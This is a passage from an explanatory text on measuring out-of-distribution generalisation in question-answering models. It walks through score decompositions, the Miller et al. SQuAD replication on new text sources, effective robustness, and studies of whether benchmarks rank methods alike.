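6. Write a contrast set of about 200 altered questions for each corpus that matters to the conclusion. At one to three minutes each, this takes three to ten hours, plus time for a second person to check the answers. With 200 questions, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about seven points either way, enough to detect drops as large as those on DROP and Quoref.

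## What a gap between familiar and unseen corpora shows

A score on an unseen corpus depends on both how well the system generalises and how hard the corpus is, so the score alone isn't enough to judge generalisation. D-Net, the winner of the MRQA shared task, scored 76.1 F1 on the six hidden corpora and 68.9 on the six whose development data its builders could use. Fisch and colleagues reported that every system scored higher on the hidden corpora, so those corpora were probably easier, and D-Net's higher score on them doesn't show that it generalised better there.

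### Reference points for difficulty

Separating them takes a second score on the same corpus, from a reader who is not at the same disadvantage. One option is the reference point that Talmor and Berant used, the same network trained on the target corpus. Let s be a network's score on its own training corpus, m its score on a new corpus, and t the score the same kind of network gets on the new corpus after training on it. The fall from s to m then splits into two parts:

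s − m = (s − t) + (t − m).

The first part reflects how hard the new corpus is for this kind of network, and the second reflects lack of training on it. Dividing the second part by t gives the relative loss. The table applies this to the BERT-Base systems that Sen and Saffari trained, with SQuAD 2.0 as the familiar corpus (s = 75.6).

| New corpus | m | t | Total fall | Difficulty (s − t) | Lack of training (t − m) | Relative loss |
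|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 41.1 | 60.1 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 19.0 | 32% |
| QuAC | 20.2 | 33.3 | 55.4 | 42.3 | 13.1 | 39% |

The total drop in score is much larger on QuAC than on NewsQA, but lack of training lowers the score by fewer points on QuAC. As a share of the score the network could reach, however, the loss from lack of training is larger on QuAC. Which comparison matters depends on the purpose, so it is best to publish s, m and t and let readers choose.

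A network trained on the target corpus is an imperfect reference point because it also learns that corpus's answer conventions and shortcuts, so t − m reflects more than a difference in reading comprehension. If the target's training set is tiny, t can also fall below m, as it did for CQ in Talmor and Berant's experiments.

Human scores avoid both problems, but they depend heavily on who answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues got 86.8 F1 on SQuAD from crowdworkers. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues answered about 1,000 SQuAD questions themselves and got 95.1, after practising on 500 training examples and comparing their answers with the reference answers to learn how much detail SQuAD expects. The change in score when the same people move from one corpus to another is more informative than their score on either one.

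### SQuAD's procedure on four kinds of text

Miller and colleagues tested both people and systems in what is probably the cleanest experiment on unfamiliar text in reading comprehension. They built four new tests by repeating SQuAD's procedure on different sources: Wikipedia articles from the list that SQuAD's makers had sampled, *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the passage lengths to SQuAD's and gave crowdworkers the same instructions, interface and time, with pay adjusted for inflation. Each test has between 7,938 and 10,065 questions.

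They then ran more than 100 systems that other researchers had submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard. The systems were still on CodaLab, so nobody had to retrain them or guess their settings.

To interpret the results, Miller and colleagues split the gap between two tests into three terms. They write it in terms of loss, but it works equally well for scores. Let A(old test) and A(new test) be the observed scores, and let A(old source) and A(new source) be the scores the system would get on an endless supply of questions from each source. Then

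A(old test) − A(new test) = [A(old test) − A(old source)] + [A(old source) − A(new source)] + [A(new source) − A(new test)].

The difference between a system's scores on the old and new tests has three parts. The first is the adaptivity gap, the inflation that comes from years of choosing systems by their scores on the old test. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of changing the source of the questions. The third is sampling error, since the new test has a limited number of questions. Nobody can measure these parts separately, but a well-chosen new test can make one of them small. The new Wikipedia questions come from nearly the same source as the old ones, so the distribution gap should be close to zero, and any large drop in scores would point to adaptive overfitting.

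Systems scored 1.5 F1 lower on average on the new Wikipedia test. The 95% interval for a single system's score averaged 0.6 points either way, but that may be too narrow because the 7,938 questions come from only 48 articles.

Scores across systems also show little sign of overfitting. Plotted against scores on the old test, scores on the new one lie close to a straight line with a slope of 0.92. Overfitting should have made the new scores level off in later systems, which owed more to feedback from the old test, while the old scores kept rising. Between AllenNLP's version of BiDAF, an older network, and XLNet, the score on the old test rose by 17.9 points and the score on the new one by 15.8. Even if overfitting caused the whole difference, it would account for only about two of the 17.9 points.

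Miller and colleagues reasonably conclude that there is no evidence of adaptive overfitting, though mild overfitting would also produce a slope slightly below 1. The more likely explanation for the lower scores is that the new Wikipedia questions are a little harder or less clean. People lost 2.7 points on them, more than the average system did, even though they had not tuned themselves to SQuAD's test set.

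On the other three sources, systems and people parted ways.

| New test | Average drop for systems | Drop for people |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

These drops are all measured from the original SQuAD. The new Wikipedia test is a better baseline because the same researchers collected it in the same way as the other three tests. Compared with that baseline, the average system loses about 16 points on Amazon reviews, while people lose 0.3, which is well within the error of a score based on 1,000 questions.

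Averages over 100 systems include many weak ones, so it helps to look at individual scores too.

| Reader | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| BiDAF (AllenNLP) | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

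A model could match people on SQuAD and still read product reviews less well than they did. XLNet matched people on SQuAD but finished more than ten points behind them on Amazon. Its results were unusual, though, because on the *New York Times* questions it lost nearly 10 points of F1 but 40 of exact match. It may often have found the right place but got the boundaries of the answer wrong. XLNet-123, a variant without that problem, still finished 6.4 points behind people on Amazon.

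### Why it helps to change only the text

Corpora made by different people, such as SQuAD and NewsQA, differ in several ways at once. Even human F1 differs by about 10 points between these two, according to Miller and colleagues. In their own experiment, they deliberately changed only one thing and used the new Wikipedia test as a control for accidental changes. For example, they had to use a different crowdsourcing platform from the original, and they had workers handle up to five paragraphs at a time instead of a whole article. These changes also affected the new Wikipedia test, where systems lost only 1.5 points, so they can't explain a loss of 17 points.

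That supports the causal claim that replacing Wikipedia paragraphs with Amazon reviews, under this procedure, lowers these systems' scores by about 16 points. The effect includes everything that follows from the replacement, including changes in the questions, since crowdworkers asked different things about Amazon reviews than about Wikipedia paragraphs. In hand-labelled samples of 192 questions, the share that required world knowledge to connect the wording of the question with the passage rose from 8.3% on SQuAD to 18.8% on Amazon and 20.3% on Reddit.

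Miller and colleagues tested whether such shifts explain the drops. They took each system's SQuAD score on each type of answer, then reweighted those scores to match the mix of answer types in the new test. If the drop occurred because the new test had more of the types a system answers poorly, the reweighted score would predict it. For Reddit, the reweighting predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, but the actual average loss was 14.0. Reweighting by how much the question and the answer sentence differ in structure predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and reweighting by the kind of reasoning predicted almost no loss. Malformed questions and answers don't explain the drop either, because removing them from the Amazon test changed the average score by less than 0.1 points.

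The experiment therefore identifies the source of the text as the cause, but not what makes reviews and Reddit posts hard for systems. The reweighting could also miss a difference that none of the categories captures, such as slang or loose punctuation, and the researchers leave that question open.

They also ran several MRQA systems on the new tests. Delphi beat every SQuAD system on Reddit and Amazon, and by more than its SQuAD score would predict. Many of the other MRQA systems showed little or no such advantage despite training on the same six corpora. So more varied training data can help with unfamiliar text, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

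### Effective robustness

Saying that a system did better on unfamiliar data than its SQuAD score would predict requires a way to predict one score from the other. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) turned this idea into a measure called effective robustness, the part of a system's score on unfamiliar data that its score on familiar data does not predict.

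The calculation begins with a group of baseline systems. For each one, let x be its score on the familiar test, as a proportion between 0 and 1, and y its score on the unfamiliar one. The logit of x is ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. On that scale, going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The points for different systems usually lie close to a straight line after this change, so one fits

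logit(y) = w·logit(x) + b

and converts the prediction back into a score. Effective robustness is the actual score minus the predicted one.

The Amazon results can serve as a worked example. A real baseline would use many systems, but two are enough for the arithmetic. BiDAF (77.2 and 56.2) and BERT-Large (92.7 and 80.8) give w = 0.90 and b = −0.85. For a reader who scores 95.1 on SQuAD, the line predicts

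logit(y) = 0.90 × 2.97 − 0.85 = 1.82, or y = 86.0%.

People scored 92.1, so their effective robustness is about 6 points. XLNet scored 81.7, which is 4 points below the line. XLNet-123 did better than BERT-Large on Amazon, but its score of 85.7 is almost exactly the 85.6 that the line predicts from its SQuAD score.

The same reasoning applies to D-Net, using an ordinary straight line. A line fitted to the eleven MRQA systems, predicting their average scores on the twelve held-out corpora from their averages on the training corpora, has a slope of 1.31 and accounts for 98% of the variance. D-Net led the BERT-Large baseline by 7.8 points on the training corpora, so the line predicts a lead of 10.2 points on the held-out ones. The actual lead was 10.7. The system with adversarial training, which its builders designed to generalise, scored about half a point below the line.

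### A trend across 350 systems

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the measure on a much larger scale, testing over 350 models, from 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 question-answering corpora. SQuAD was the familiar corpus. The other 15 were Miller and colleagues' four tests and the MRQA versions of eleven corpora. The baseline line came from models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD to predict spans.

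For nearly everything the researchers varied, a change that raised a model's SQuAD score usually raised its average on the other corpora by about the amount the trend predicts. Networks with quite different architectures followed the same trend when fine-tuned to select spans. Model size had little effect on effective robustness, and neither did training only a small part of the network. RXF and FreeLB, two training methods designed to improve robustness, gave no noticeable benefit on these corpora.

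The exceptions were mostly models with little or no training on SQuAD. Some received only the passage and question (zero-shot use). Others also received a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to the network (in-context learning). Both groups scored clearly higher on the other corpora than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. Models fine-tuned on a small number of examples to write out their answers were also above the line, but the advantage of the GPT models among them shrank as the number of examples grew from 16 to 1,024.

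The best model on SQuAD was fully fine-tuned. It beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD and did about as well on the other corpora, so its larger gap is not a reason to avoid fine-tuning. A model can have high effective robustness because it does well on unfamiliar corpora or because it does badly on the familiar one, so someone choosing a system should look at the actual scores first.

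The average over 15 corpora also hides differences between them. On SearchQA, a higher SQuAD score brought less improvement than on the other corpora, and zero-shot and in-context models generally had no advantage, except for GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT. On DROP, fine-tuned models improved slowly until they reached about 70 F1 on SQuAD and quickly after that, so a single line fits the results badly. Most of the data points come from one training run per model, but Awadalla and colleagues repeated the training for RoBERTa-Large and found that its robustness differed little between runs.

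### The choice of the familiar corpus

The result for zero-shot models has a deeper problem, because SQuAD is not familiar to them in the same sense. Fine-tuning on SQuAD trains a model on its answer conventions and question style, which raises the model's SQuAD score, x. Zero-shot models lack this training, so their x is lower, the line predicts a lower y, and they look robust by comparison.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this effect with images. It compared networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with networks trained on YFCC, a collection of images with captions. The unfamiliar test was a newer version of ImageNet's test set. The YFCC networks looked more robust when the familiar test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet networks mostly looked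 more robust when the familiar test was drawn from YFCC. Both comparisons used the same networks and the same scores on the unfamiliar test.

Their remedy is to predict the unfamiliar score from both familiar scores at once:

logit(y) = w₁·logit(x₁) + w₂·logit(x₂) + b.

In a similar comparison on small images, Shi and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet had an effective robustness of 3.9 points when CIFAR-10 was the only familiar test, but 0.6 points when both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were used. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from the choice of familiar test.

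They did not test language models, so their findings give reason to doubt the size of the zero-shot advantage in question answering but do not show that it is absent. The same correction would be hard to apply to a zero-shot language model, which has no obvious second corpus to supply x₂.

### Whether different corpora rank methods alike

If scores on a familiar corpus predict scores on unfamiliar ones so well, one corpus may be enough for comparing methods. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) provide the broadest evidence for this view in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* They trained 20 methods, published between 2016 and 2020, separately on each of 32 benchmarks, tested them on the same benchmark's test set, and compared the resulting rankings. This tests whether a method that is better on SQuAD is also better on NewsQA after retraining, but not whether one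 trained system can handle both.

Among six corpora with questions written by people, Kendall's τ between rankings of twenty methods ran from 0.69 (Natural Questions and DROP) to 0.94 (SQuAD and QAMR). Ignoring ties, the share of method pairs in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ)/2. Twenty methods make 190 pairs, so about 6 pairs change order between SQuAD and QAMR, about 12 between SQuAD and NewsQA (τ = 0.87), and about 29 between Natural Questions and DROP.

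Liu and colleagues conclude, with good evidence, that the improvements of those years were not specific to SQuAD. But the corpora agree partly because the methods differed so widely, scoring from 64.9 to 89.1 exact match on SQuAD. Almost any sensible test would rank BERT above a network from 2016. The results are weaker evidence about how two methods half a point apart would compare on another corpus.

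Agreement between two rankings is also weak evidence that both tests measure reading. Liu and colleagues built a corpus from lists of database facts, such as "Mae Jemison profession astronaut", with varied names for the same person or relation. It contains no natural sentences, yet the methods ranked much as they did on SQuAD. Another artificial corpus had passages of 150 random words and questions that were garbled copies of the words around the answer. Its rankings matched SQuAD's for methods without pretraining but not for pretrained ones. Two corpora can produce similar rankings because both reward matching words with similar meanings, even if neither requires much understanding.

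The methods ranked differently on some benchmarks than on the rest. On bAbI, a set of tasks about a simulated toy world, methods tended to get nearly everything right or do no better than chance, so the ranking was not very informative. On a corpus of fill-in-the-blank questions about CNN articles, one older method did unusually badly, a weakness that testing on SQuAD alone would not have revealed. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method struggled because parts of its text processing had been designed around SQuAD.

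### What held-out corpora add

These results support the view that held-out corpora add little to a ranking and mostly confirm what familiar data already showed. They also support the opposing view that held-out corpora are needed to measure how much performance is lost and to find the systems that don't follow the pattern.

The first view is right in a fairly common case, when the systems all trained on the same data in the same way and differ a good deal in strength. Their scores on familiar data will then usually rank them nearly correctly, so a researcher with little money could reasonably use those scores to discard the weaker half.

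But nobody can predict the size of the loss from a ranking. The trends for *New York Times* articles and Amazon reviews are equally regular, yet systems lose 3.8 points on the articles and 17.4 on the reviews. Nobody could have known these losses, or the slope of either line, without collecting the questions. For someone deciding whether a system is good enough to read product reviews, the size of the loss matters more than the ranking.

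The trend is also too loose to separate strong systems. XLNet and XLNet-123 were 0.2 points apart on SQuAD and 4.0 apart on Amazon, where their order was reversed. A line fitted to a hundred systems with a wide range of scores can still be off by several points for individual systems, which is about as much as the leading systems differ. Scores on different corpora may also be correlated because the corpora share artefacts, in which case a regular trend is not evidence of reading comprehension.

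One unseen corpus is not enough to identify the exceptions. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied this by fine-tuning OPT and OLMo 2 models on one natural language inference corpus and scoring them on seven others at many points during training. At each point, they calculated how far the score on each unseen corpus was above or below what the familiar score predicted. This is the same kind of difference as effective robustness, applied to one model as it trains.

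Boglioni and colleagues found that models that did better than expected on one unseen corpus did not consistently do so on others. If generalisation were a single trait, they would tend to. For the same two corpora, the correlation between results could be strongly positive for one model and negative for another. A 30-billion-parameter OPT model trained on SNLI scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

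The experiment used at most 128 training examples and three runs per model, so some of the inconsistency is probably noise, and results may differ for reading comprehension. The inconsistency is still a reason not to summarise robustness in one number. A system might beat the trend on an average of 15 corpora because of its results on just three of them, which readers could see only from the separate scores.

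### Models that nobody fine-tuned on one corpus

Interpreting a gap between familiar and unseen corpora requires knowing which corpus is familiar. For a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD, it is SQuAD. Current language models are not trained on a single chosen corpus, and SQuAD may be familiar to them because they were trained on its passages, its questions or similar tasks.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) accepts that truly unfamiliar datasets are hard to define for models trained on text from across the web, and avoids the problem by training a small model from scratch. The training text is a set of simple stories generated by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors. The researchers then added errors to a chosen share of the words in the test text. Because they controlled all the training text, they knew that the errors were new to the model. Results from such a small model may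 not carry over to a web-trained one.

Another approach is to make the corpus equally familiar to every model. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's training set. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Among the five benchmarks they class as question answering, it rose from 0.61 to 0.83, so the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on two benchmarks rose from about 80% to 92%.

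Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore came from unequal preparation, which fits what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found about practice on similar tasks. This also means the agreement Liu and colleagues saw can't be assumed for models tested as released, because their methods had all trained on the corpus in question and released models have not.

The evidence about reading is limited because only one of the five question-answering benchmarks, BoolQ, supplies a passage. The procedure also leaves no corpus unseen, because every model trains on every benchmark before the test. It measures what a model could achieve after adaptation, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports a similar increase in agreement between two sets of mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning that needs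 no separate training set. This method could suit held-out reading corpora, many of which have no training set, but it would still test adapted models.

The design Miller and colleagues used is probably the most useful one for testing a model as released. If the same people write questions about encyclopedia articles and product reviews under the same instructions, the difference between a model's two scores measures the effect of the change in text, whatever the model trained on. Human scores on the same questions show how much of that difference is due to difficulty. The design doesn't require fitting a line to other models' scores or deciding which corpus is familiar. It still needs new questions, because Miller and colleagues' tests have been public since 2020 and a model may have trained on them.

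### What each result permits

The table sets out what a reader can infer from common results, and what remains open.

| Result | Reasonable inference | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| A system scores lower on an unseen corpus than on its training corpus, with no other reference | The system will make more errors on material like this | Whether the corpus is unfamiliar or just harder |
| The same network scores much higher after training on the target corpus | Examples from that corpus would help | Whether they teach reading, answer conventions or shortcuts |
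| Scores hold up on new questions from the same source and procedure | Reuse of the old test has inflated scores little | Performance on any other kind of text |
| Only the text changes, and systems lose far more than people | The change of text caused the loss, and general difficulty explains little of it | Which feature of the text is responsible |
| Familiar scores predict unseen scores closely across many systems | Familiar scores give a good rough ranking of similar systems | The order of close rivals, and the size of the loss on the next corpus |
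| A system scores above the fitted line | It does better on unseen corpora than others with its familiar score | Whether it is the best system to use, and whether another familiar corpus would give the same result |
| A system beats expectations on one unseen corpus | It has some advantage on that corpus, if the margin exceeds sampling error | Whether the advantage extends to other corpora |
| Two corpora rank methods alike when each method trains on both | Improvements in method carry over after retraining | Whether one trained system transfers, and whether either corpus tests reading |
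| Rankings agree only after every model gets the same fine-tuning | Unequal practice caused much of the earlier disagreement | Which model is best as released |
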